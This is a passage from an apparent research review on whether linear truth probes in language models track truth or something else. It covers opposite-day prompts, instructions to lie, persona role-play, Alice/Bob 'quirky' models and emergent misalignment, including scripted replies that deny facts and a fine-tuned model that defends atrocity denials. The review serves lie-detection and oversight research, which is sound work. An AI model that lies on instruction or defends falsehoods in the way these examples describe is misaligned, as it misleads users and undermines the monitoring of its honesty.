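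On the science questions, the probe trained with premises had an E3 of 0.04 and an E4 of 1.26. Together these imply that negating the premises moved the probe's output for the hypothesis in the opposite direction, on average by about a quarter as much as the original premises had moved it. Reminders can explain why true premises help, but not why denying them makes the right answer look less true. Local completion and writer belief can explain both results, since a writer who rejects the reasons for an answer is less likely to accept or write it.

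Negation worked much less well on the pictures. The same kind of probe gave supported hypotheses a score of 0.86 after an affirmed description and 0.79 after a negated one, and E3 was 0.76. If someone says that "Four children are playing in some water" is a wrong description, we have little reason to think that the children are wet. A simple explanation for the high score is that the probe partly responds to the association between "water" and "wet". This is simpler than supposing that the description is wrong in only one detail. The model's own output was also almost the same after affirmed and negated descriptions (0.57 and 0.58).

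### Context that should make no difference

Random letters in the premise had a surprisingly large effect. Such a premise might read 'The statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." is correct.' For the mean-difference probe trained without premises, E1 was 0.68 on the science questions and 0.99 on the pictures, so gibberish moved the probe nearly as much as a relevant description did. Unrelated premises had slightly larger effects, with E2 at 0.79 and 1.10. Training with premises reduced all four figures to between 0.51 and 0.73. The problem remained in a larger model, Llama-2-13B, where E1 for the probe trained without premises rose to 1.48 on the science questions.

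These scores overstate the problem somewhat. They count movement in either direction and divide by the premise effect, so the ratio can be large for a hypothesis that the real premise barely moved. Schouten and colleagues limited the influence of extreme cases by using trimmed averages. The systematic differences in the table show that relevant premises still had an effect that gibberish lacked.

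If the probe read only truth, gibberish before the statement should not affect it. Local completion explains the effect better, because unfamiliar text can alter a model's predictions in many ways, and E1 for the model's own output was 0.96 on the science questions and 1.18 on the pictures. Writer belief could also explain some of the effect, since a writer who calls gibberish correct is not very reliable.

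Schouten and colleagues looked for layers at which the probes were accurate but ignored the premises, and found none. They also compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version. In later layers, the tuned model's probes depended more on whether the text affirmed or negated a premise, which suggests that tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true. (In a separate experiment, changing the activations of a premise also changed the probe's score for the hypothesis.)

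The picture results have another weakness, because in SNLI the hypothesis alone is often enough to guess whether the premise supports it. One probe reached 63 percent accuracy without responding to the premises. Comparing scores for the same hypothesis after different premises, rather than overall accuracy, avoids this problem.

### When the direction itself turns

Context can move a claim along a fixed truth direction, or it can change which direction separates true from false. Suppose that v is the difference between the average true and false activations without context, and w is the same difference with context. A mean-difference probe trained without context uses v as its direction, so when it scores the texts with context, the gap between true and false is

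v·w = |v| |w| cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and w. The gap shrinks as θ grows, vanishes at 90 degrees and reverses beyond that.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this angle in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They used fact-checked claims paired with evidence, claims about films paired with a synopsis, legal texts, and a set whose contexts either agree or conflict with what models have usually learned. They told the model to support each statement in one prompt and to reject it in another. They then subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one, with and without context.

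In early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The angle then fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, but it never reached zero. After the minimum, it mostly stayed level, though in three of the models it rose again for political claims and for contexts that conflict with stored knowledge. In Llama's final layer, conflicting contexts turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text. Contexts that agreed with stored knowledge turned it at most 2.5 degrees further than random text, and sometimes turned it less.

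Context also tended to lengthen the vector. In Llama's final layer, the ratio of squared lengths ranged from 1.01 to 1.34, so the vector was at most about 16 percent longer. Results for the other models were mixed.

These measurements probably don't concern truth. For a true statement, the vector is "support" minus "reject", and for a false one it is "reject" minus "support". Swapping the labels would reverse both vectors and leave the angle and the ratio unchanged. The two measures therefore show how context changes the representation of an answer the model has been told to give, whether or not that answer is true. Adarsh and colleagues also trained probes across statements. These probes do depend on the labels, and they were usually most accurate in the middle layers. The angles correlated only weakly with changes in the model's output probabilities, so the rotation is probably not just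 a by-product of changes in the most likely answer.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest reversals in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, Google's open chat model. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "Yes" correct for half and "No" for the other half, so a probe could not succeed by preferring one word. They appended each answer to each question in turn and recorded the model's activations over the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

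To follow this probe through a conversation, they computed a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions q, where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual answer and φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe gives non-factual answers higher scores on average.

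A shift that affects both answers equally does not change the margin. This is useful because a change of format alone can cause such a shift. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that moving statements from plain text into a chat changed the offset of its probe's scores but not the direction. However, the margin is a sum, so a few questions with very large gaps can outweigh many with small gaps.

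In the simplest test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In its scripted reply, the model plays along by saying that today is not opposite day, so it will not give opposite answers. When asked whether the Fortune 500 are US companies, for example, the model says that they are all based in Antarctica. It also says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

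Before this exchange, the probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly. The announcement greatly reduced the separation, and the two examples reversed it. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Both directions reversed in Qwen3 14B too, though with more noise. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

Local completion predicts this reversal, because the prompt makes the wrong answer the likely one. Writer belief does not, at least in its simple form, since someone playing opposite day still knows which answers are right. It could explain the reversal only if the model treated the examples as sincere, which is implausible because the prompt announces the game. Truth and training frequency don't predict the reversal either, because the prompt changes neither the facts nor how often a statement appeared in the training data.

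### Where in the model the reversal happens

An instruction to lie has a similar effect. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced this effect across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed the direction from false to true statements under an instruction to be honest and again under an instruction to lie, keeping only cases in which the model followed the instruction. The two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers. From the middle layers on, the lying direction rotated until it was nearly opposite to the honest one. The pattern held across a wide range of wordings of the instruction.

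The parallel stage fits truth or the writer's belief, since lying doesn't change what a liar believes, while the opposite stage fits local completion. Jayabahu's probes changed in the same order in the secret-bit game, detecting the true bit in middle layers and the prescribed answer near the end. A probe's layer may therefore determine which of these explanations fits it.

Yang and colleagues found the same rotation when they told the model to agree with a user who always gave a wrong opinion, as in "Beijing is a city in Serbia. I believe the statement is True." This version is less useful for telling the rival explanations apart, because the user's belief, the instructed answer and the likely answer are all the same.

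They also found it in a task unrelated to truth, which was to identify whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. The left-right direction turned in later layers, as the truth direction had. One explanation is that later layers convert what the model has computed into the answer the prompt requires, whatever the subject.

### A probe that withstands opposite day

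Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their original probe detected the appropriate answer, which had happened to match the facts. They therefore refitted it on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the appropriate and factual answers differed in part of the training data. They labelled the answers by the facts in both cases, and the new probe separated factual from non-factual answers under both conditions.

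Jayabahu recommends the same remedy and also advises scoring one frozen direction across all conditions before treating differences between refitted probes as changes in the model. Lampinen and colleagues did this in their later experiments, keeping the refitted direction fixed and changing only the point in the conversation at which they asked the questions.

### Conversations that flip some answers and not others

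One of their conversations, which team member Murray Shanahan had published with Singler in 2024, is about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. A different system had produced the model's side of both. Lampinen and colleagues replayed them to Gemma as though it had written those replies, then asked general questions and questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the subjective qualities of experience.)

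By the end of each conversation, the margin on the topic questions had become negative, while the margin on general facts was roughly unchanged. The same happened with the original probe. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
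| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

If the conversation had made the model reverse every answer, as opposite day did, the general questions would have flipped too, but they stayed stable. Local completion and writer belief both predict this selective change. After a long defence of chakras, another claim in their favour is likely to come next, and a writer who believes in chakras would think it true. The same writer knows that sound cannot cross a vacuum and will probably say so.

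Some of the stability on general questions may come from how Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer. They chose it partly by how well the probe classified those questions after the conversations, which favours layers where the classification stays accurate. Their layer-by-layer results reduce this concern. The classification of the topic questions reversed at about the first layer where a probe could detect factuality, roughly a third of the way through the model, and the order of the conditions stayed the same in later layers.

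This differs from the gradual rotation under an instruction to lie, where middle layers still matched the honest direction. In the conversations, the original ranking does not seem to survive at any readable layer. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the contrast needs a direct test.

One weakness of the consciousness questions as a test of truth is that nobody can check whether a model experiences qualia, so the answer labeled "factual" is in effect the model's default denial. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation because its questions should have less ambiguous answers.

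The reversal occurs whether Gemma or another system wrote the replies. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The oddity of another system's replies is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal. Model size seems to matter more. The 12B model showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4B model showed little reliable change, though the 4B model may just be worse at using long contexts.

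Probes trained without labels, using CCS, did no better. Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90 percent of general questions correctly without a conversation. After the conversations, these probes often scored at or below chance on the topic questions, and sometimes on general facts too. Burns and colleagues had found in 2022 that CCS withstood a short series of wrong answers, but it did not withstand these longer, more persuasive conversations.

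### Changing roles and telling stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin on the consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Local completion and writer belief both predict this. If the conversation were gradually convincing the model, the margin would not reverse with every message.

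A late correction also moved the scores quickly. At the end of the chakras conversation, the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic. The scripted reply criticises the earlier claims. This one exchange moved the margin on chakras considerably back towards the facts, though not above zero. It also reduced the margin on general facts, which nobody had questioned, while Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent. The probe's margin can therefore fall without a matching change in the model's answers.

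Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows or believes. They support this with a test in which the user asks for a science fiction story and the model writes one. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, becoming conscious changed the margin more, but still much less than the conversations did.

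The stories' weaker effect is evidence against the idea that the probe responds to any repeated mention of a claim, since a story can repeat its premise many times. It doesn't show whether the probe tracks likely wording or the writer's belief, because both explanations predict it. An assistant that has finished a story will probably answer the next science question normally, and a novelist who writes about cities inside the sun doesn't believe in them. The stories also differ from the conversations in subject and number of turns, so their fictional framing may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

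### Truth within a supposed situation

A defender of truth probes can reply that a score should change with context if the context changes what the claim is about. "The children are wet" has no truth value until someone specifies which picture it describes. Similarly, if a conversation is set in a world where chakras exist, "Chakras carry energy" might be true of that world. The title of Schouten and colleagues' paper comes from a task in language acquisition research, in which people judge whether a sentence is true of a given situation. A probe that did this well would be detecting truth relative to the text.

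*Probing the Geometry of Truth* makes a related distinction between factual correctness and grounding in context. If a passage contains a false claim, an answer that repeats it is grounded in the passage but factually wrong. According to Adarsh and colleagues, the paper found that probes trained on factual statements also work on questions about a passage and on summaries. This only partly supports the reply, because an answer that matches the passage is usually also the more likely one.

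The table compares these accounts with the results of Lampinen and colleagues' refitted probe. Each entry describes how adding context should change the ranking of factual and non-factual answers.

| Context and questions | Refitted probe | Facts or training frequency | Local completion | Writer belief | Truth in the supposed situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day, general facts | No reversal | No reversal | Reversal | No reversal | No reversal |
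| Chakras conversation, general facts | No reversal | No reversal | No reversal | No reversal | No reversal |
| Chakras conversation, chakras | Reversal | No reversal | Reversal | Reversal | Reversal, if the conversation sets the situation |
| Argument, consciousness | Alternates with the role | No reversal | Alternates | Alternates | No alternation |
| Story, related questions | Little change | No reversal | Little change | Little change | Little change, if the questions are about the real world |

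The argument between two people about whether a model is conscious is the hardest case for the reply. Both speakers are talking about the same model in the same situation, so the truth about it cannot change when the speaker changes. A defender could say that each speaker sets up a separate situation in which that speaker is right, but then the probe would be detecting what the current speaker believes, as the writer-belief hypothesis claims.

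Writer belief is the only account that fits every row without an extra condition. But only the opposite-day row favors it over local completion, and the refitted probe was trained on opposite-day prompts. The regression may have learned to cancel the effect of those prompts while still responding to likelihood in other contexts.

A fairer test would be to announce opposite day at the end of the chakras conversation. If Gemma then answered questions about chakras with the opposite of what its character had claimed, denials would be the likely answers, but the character would still believe in chakras. A probe that detects likelihood should favour the denials, and one that detects the character's belief should favour the claims. The denials would also be true, so to separate truth from likelihood the test would need claims that the character has right as well as ones it has wrong.

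How easily a model can set aside a supposition also affects probe scores. *Believe It or Not* compared false facts supplied in a prompt with false facts implanted by training. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes gave high scores to both. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model its training had included false facts and encouraged it to scrutinise its beliefs. This lowered the scores of the prompted falsehoods more than those of the implanted ones.

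We would expect this if the model had accepted the prompted facts only for the sake of the conversation. But a warning about false facts also makes the correct answer a more likely continuation and suggests a more sceptical writer. To support the supposed-situation reading in particular, researchers would need to ask about the same false fact in two ways after the same text, once about the supposed world and once about the real one. A probe that tracks truth relative to a situation should give the claim a high score in the first case and a low one in the second. Local completion predicts the same scores if the model answers both questions well, so the most useful items would be those the model gets wrong.

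## Speakers and personas who believe something false

Long conversations change several things at once. For example, a character who comes to believe in chakras also becomes likely to praise them. Researchers have more control when they give one person in the text a particular false belief. They can then test the quoted-speaker hypothesis by quoting that person, or the writer-belief hypothesis by making that person the writer or the model's persona.

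### Alice's opinion of a film

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested quoted speakers with texts in which Alice gives a verdict on a film review and then the writer gives one. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert and says that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. The researchers chose Alice's verdict at random, and the two texts in each contrast pair differ only in the writer's verdict.

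The researchers tried CCS and two simpler methods that need no labels. PCA finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters. On Chinchilla's activations, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately but did poorly on the review's actual sentiment. This happened at every layer they tried. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

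The activations still contained the review's sentiment. In plots, they formed two groups by Alice's opinion, and each group split again by sentiment. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels also did well, although the researchers measured its accuracy on its training data. The methods trained without labels seem to have found Alice's opinion because it was the more prominent difference.

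Farquhar and colleagues warn that this difference may reflect only whether the writer's "positive" or "negative" repeats Alice's, not what she believes. The introduction adds another complication, because if everyone copies Alice, the answer that matches hers is also the likely next word and probably what the writer thinks. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a probe on these prompts and apply it unchanged to prompts in which everyone contradicts Alice. A probe that detects likely wording or the writer's belief should then favour the opposite answer, while one that detects Alice's belief or the repeated word should still favour hers.

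In another experiment, Alice sorts short texts by topic, choosing between two numbered options. The example answers are correct except when the topic is a company, because Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means usually found the correct topic.

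The probes that predicted Alice's wrong answer were tracking what she would say, as the local completion hypothesis predicts. A repeated word can't explain this result, because Alice has not yet answered the question about the new text. Her belief can't explain it either, because the prompt makes clear that she gives the wrong answer on purpose, so she presumably knows the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless expect language models to represent many people's beliefs, because tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people think would help a model predict internet text. They therefore doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would have only a few truth-like features for researchers to choose between.

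### Noor's milk pitcher

Some evidence that models represent a character's belief separately from the facts comes from Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story ends with a claim about what is in the pitcher, which gives four cases:

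| Noor | Claim about the pitcher | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Misses the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Misses the swap | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the claim from Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they trained one logistic regression to predict whether the claim was true in the story and another to predict whether the main character believed it. The truth regressions were accurate for many heads, especially in the middle layers. The belief regressions did no better than chance for most heads, but their accuracy exceeded 80 percent for a group in the middle layers.

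Belief is harder to read because it depends on two facts together. Noor believes a claim if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she missed it. As with negation, a linear probe cannot compute this from separate features for "true in the story" and "saw the swap". If all four cases are equally common, such a probe can get at most three of them right, or 75 percent. Probes on the best heads scored higher, so those heads probably represent the combination, although the best scores among so many heads will be partly luck.

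Zhu and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify all four cases at once. They take these probes' success as evidence that some heads encode both beliefs together. But each row of the table has its own combination of "true in the story" and "saw the swap", so a four-way probe could succeed using only those two features. The separate probe for the character's belief is better evidence.

The truth probe could be detecting agreement with the most recent event instead of truth, because the true claim matches the latest change to the pitcher in both versions.

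When asked what the character believed, Mistral was right 95 percent of the time if the character had seen the change and 33 percent of the time if not. A probe can therefore detect a belief that the model mostly fails to use when it answers.

### Which belief the training data select

If the activations contain both the truth and what Noor believes, either could be the basis of an accurate probe. Which one the probe reads depends on the training data. In a mean-difference probe, each feature's weight depends on Δ, the gap between its averages for true and false statements. Suppose that both features take the values +1 and −1, and that the labels record truth in the story:

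| Stories in the training set | Δ for truth | Δ for Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Noor always sees the swap | 2 | 2 |
| Noor sees it in three stories out of four | 2 | 1 |
| Noor sees it in half of the stories | 2 | 0 |
| Noor never sees it | 2 | −2 |

Only the half-and-half mixture removes Noor's belief from the probe's direction.

The usual training sentences about cities and translations resemble the first row, because the implied writer of a true sentence believes it. A probe trained on them could therefore give full weight to the writer's belief.

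### Models that make Bob's mistakes

Researchers can create a persona with false beliefs by training a model to make mistakes when a certain name appears in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They used eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

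Bob follows rules meant to produce somewhat plausible mistakes. He accepts a sum if the first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 = 78. He puts a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of the Greenwich meridian. Bob agrees with Alice on some questions, so a probe can't recover the truth by reversing his answers.

Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of linear probe on Alice's contexts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same. They then tested the probes on Bob's contexts, where a probe that tracks the model's answer should reproduce Bob's errors. They also trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate the case where people can check only easy answers and the model gets difficult ones wrong.

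They measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here AUROC measures how well the probe ranks Bob's items by truth. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. On the hard questions, the average floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

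| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | 81% | 68% |
| Mean difference on the prompt alone | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

These results depend on the layer. The probes usually tracked the truth in middle layers, but in later layers they sometimes reproduced the model's output, including Bob's errors. The percentages are for the earliest layer where a probe nearly matched its best performance on data like its training data. Mallen and colleagues chose layers this way partly because they had seen probes transfer better in middle layers. Jayabahu notes the same pattern in the secret-bit game.

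Late layers still encode the truth in Bob's contexts, but a probe trained on Alice's contexts fails to transfer to Bob's. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on true labels in Bob's contexts, its AUROC at the final layer was about 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's contexts.

Methods without labels were less dependable than they appear in the table. When the researchers trained CCS on all the data, including Bob's contexts, it recovered only 15 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions. On Mistral-7B, varying the prompt wording reduced the share of the gap that CCS recovered from 67 percent to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 percent.

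### What Bob might believe

The middle-layer results are strong evidence against local completion, because in Bob's contexts the likely answer is the one Bob would give. They are weaker evidence against writer belief, because the training never makes clear whether Bob believes his answers. He could be mistaken, lying or following a rule.

Bob's role also varies across the twelve question sets. In eight of them, his name marks him as the person answering. In the other four, the prompt asks what he thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Paris is in the Northern hemisphere?" The literally correct answer then depends on what Bob thinks, even if he is wrong, so he is closer to a quoted speaker than to the writer.

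Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three ways in which a model might represent what Alice and Bob know:

- Each persona's knowledge might be readable only when that persona is present. A probe could not then recover the truth in Bob's contexts.
- Both personas' knowledge might be readable in every context.
- The model might always represent the truth, or the views of a typical persona, and change its answers to suit the context. They called this the "chameleon" hypothesis.

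The transfer from Alice to Bob contradicts the first possibility. To test the second against the third, the researchers trained probes on Bob's answers in his own contexts and applied them in Alice's contexts. These probes did not simply follow the model's output either, which suggests that Bob's answers remain partly readable when only Alice is present. But many of Bob's rules depend on ordinary facts, such as a city's longitude, which a model may represent in any context without representing anything about Bob.

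These models had also learned their facts long before they were trained on Bob's errors. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so this training may have changed the models' existing knowledge only slightly. With full fine-tuning, the best probe's share on the hard questions fell from 76 to 69 percent (averaged over all models except the largest). More thorough training in a false worldview might change what probes find.

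### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) compares shallow and deep ways of giving a model false beliefs. Ten of its 15 main personas are historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and the other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona has 120 "era-believed" statements, false claims that people of the time would have accepted. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

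The researchers compared these era-believed statements with "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are also false today but which the persona would have rejected. When a model takes on the persona, the scores of a probe that detects only truth should change in the same way for both kinds, while a probe that detects the persona's beliefs should give the era-believed statements higher scores than before.

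The study uses four methods to create a historical persona:

- **System prompt.** It describes the character's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Up to 32 questions and answers give biographical facts without naming the person.
- **Persona fine-tuning.** The model trains on 300 answers written in character.
- **Open character training.** The researchers write a short account of the persona's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it on self-descriptions in character.

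The fifth method trains the model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour across many subjects. Because this creates a changed assistant rather than a historical character, the researchers tested it on other falsehoods, including denials of documented atrocities.

The methods for giving a model a historical persona changed its behaviour to different degrees. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. It did so for 98 percent of them after persona fine-tuning and for about 50 percent with 32 biographical examples. Emergent misalignment was less visible in Llama's answers to open-ended questions, of which 6 percent counted as misaligned.

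### How far the scores moved

The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. Because training can move a model's truth direction, they fitted a new probe to each retrained model. They then put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

where s is the statement's raw score, and F and T are the average scores of known false and true statements. A score of 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one. The "lift" is the change in this score after training.

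On Llama 3.3 70B, persona fine-tuning raised the score of statements believed in the persona's era by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. Emergent misalignment raised the score of its historical falsehoods by 0.28. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the increases were 0.04 for persona fine-tuning and 0.15 for emergent misalignment.

For open character training, the study reports a lift of 0.124 on Llama. It also describes this figure as the difference between the change in era-believed statements and the change in era-false statements, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the 0.05.

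Behaviour changed in a broadly similar way. The researchers had each model state one of its false claims, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama stood by the claim 14 percent of the time after persona fine-tuning, 62 percent after open character training and 56 percent after emergent misalignment. The persona-fine-tuned models were somewhat more likely to stand by statements with higher probe scores (a correlation of 0.21). The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories of statement. It defended false claims of every kind, including ones whose probe scores had barely changed.

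These results fit the idea that a model can play Darwin fluently without starting to represent his errors as true. They do not by themselves explain why the misaligned model's scores moved more. That model was tested on different statements, some of which were value judgements, such as praise for dictators, which truth probes are not trained on. But denials of atrocities are factual claims, and their scores rose by 0.29, while scores for unrelated factual controls rose by 0.01.

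The amount of training is not a sufficient explanation either. The researchers trained a model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples they used for the misaligned model. At about 7,000 examples, the lift on Llama was 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for misalignment.

A change in the probe probably did not produce the difference, because scores from the original probe rose even more than those from the new one. Misalignment did turn Llama's truth direction considerably, to a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the old direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But open character training turned the direction further at the same layer, to an average cosine of 0.40, so rotation alone does not distinguish misalignment from playing a character.

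### The protection gap

Although persona fine-tuning hardly lifted the era-believed statements, their scores did change relative to those of other falsehoods. The study calls this difference the protection gap:

gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

Here Δ is the change in the average raw score relative to the model without a persona. At layer 30 of Llama, for example, a system prompt lowered the average era-believed score by 0.91 and the average era-false score by 1.88, so the gap was 0.97. The gap can be positive even when the scores of Darwin's errors fall, as long as those of the other falsehoods fall further, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the probe started to score Darwin's errors as true.

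At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.46 for 32 examples and 0.56 for open character training. These gaps are in raw probe units, so the 0.93 cannot be compared with the lift of 0.05.

If the probe partly tracks the persona's beliefs, as the gap suggests, it should also give lower scores to the many modern truths the persona would reject. Prompting, examples and persona fine-tuning did not lower those scores. Open character training lowered them by 0.146 more than the scores of truths the persona would have accepted, according to a newly fitted probe at layer 56. On the same measure, it raised the scores of era-believed statements by 0.201 relative to era-false ones. Persona fine-tuning produced neither effect on this measure, so its large gap depends on how the researchers score the statements.

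Some of the controls are also weaker evidence than the study suggests. On Llama, replacing a persona's biographical facts with facts about the other personas still produced a gap of 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the right facts. Neutral encyclopedia facts produced a gap of about 0.35. Most of the effect may therefore come from a historical setting rather than a particular person's beliefs. On Qwen, only the right facts produced a positive gap.

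The 0.88 gap was measured at layer 30. The researchers trained the original probe on plain text and then applied it to statements in a chat. On Llama, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The results at layer 56 are therefore better evidence about truth than the controls at layer 30.

### Endorsement and truth at right angles

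The researchers also tested whether the truth probe was simply detecting what the persona would say. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was 95.2 percent accurate. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. For two random directions, the cosine similarity would typically be about 0.023 in magnitude.

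Moving an activation along one of these directions therefore hardly changes its score along the other. This is evidence that the two probes use different features, but the angle alone doesn't prove it. Roger's CCS probes were also at right angles to one another, but they may all have detected the same thing. The endorsement probe may also have learned something other than endorsement, such as the difference between a real historical error and an invented claim.

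The truth probe's own scores are more direct evidence. Without a persona, era-believed statements averaged −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97, while truths from the same period averaged +0.41. If the probe had detected how likely a claim was to have had sincere believers, the era-believed statements should have scored higher than the era-false ones. The comparison also casts some doubt on the training-frequency hypothesis, because real historical errors probably appear in print more often than invented ones. But the researchers did not choose the statements to test frequency, and modern texts often mention the aether to deny that it exists.

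*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* notes that its probe learned from straightforward facts and might detect a different property in plausible historical errors. It also notes that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. For example, a prompt about Darwin could make the aether a likelier topic and a claim about it a more natural sentence. To test whether this explains the protection gap, researchers could measure how much the prompt changes each statement's log probability and check whether the gap remains among statements whose log probabilities change equally.

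### Who is speaking

The statements in this experiment were in the user's turns. The model was playing Darwin, but the user was the one asserting, for example, that the aether carries light. A probe that detected only the current writer's belief would not be expected to follow Darwin's beliefs there, so the small increases after persona fine-tuning are weak evidence against the writer-belief hypothesis.

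This may help explain why the results differ so much from those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose probe reversed its ranking of claims about chakras after a conversation in character. They scored answers in the model's own part of the chat. Their conversations were also longer and already contained many of the character's claims.

The study of historical personas reports that moving the statements to the assistant's part of the conversation did not significantly change the results. This addresses the position of the text, but von Klinski and colleagues also object that the model did not produce the statements, so it is unclear whether it would have made these claims itself. They therefore built a dataset in which models playing characters such as a flat-earther wrote the false answers themselves.

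## Published probes tested where truth conflicts with its rivals

Von Klinski and colleagues used these answers to test nine probes built from other researchers' designs. Their dataset contains 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character.

Of the 15 characters, five could be alive today (such as an astrologer), five come from fiction (such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation), and five hold outdated beliefs (such as a medieval physician). A short system prompt sets up each one, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther." The prompt doesn't tell the model how to answer the questions, so the model has to infer what the character would say. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant cited overwhelming evidence that it was real, while the conspiracy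 theorist said the government had obviously filmed the landing on a secret Hollywood set.

Claude Opus 4.8 generated most of the questions, starting from a few that people had written. The researchers kept a question only if all three models got it right as the assistant and wrong in character, and the first author checked every one by hand.

They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even if the character would sincerely believe it, because a user sees the same false claim either way. A probe that detects truth or default belief should therefore score the characters' answers low, while one that detects the current writer's belief should score them high.

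### One prompt for both answers

Six of the nine probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, when the researchers scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it. But every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a persona prompt, so a probe that only detected role-play would have a perfect score.

To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the persona prompt, as if the character had given each one, a setup they call shared-persona prefill. The false answer is now the likelier one, the one the character believes and the one that suits the prompt, so two rivals to truth, local completion and writer belief, both predict an AUROC near 0.

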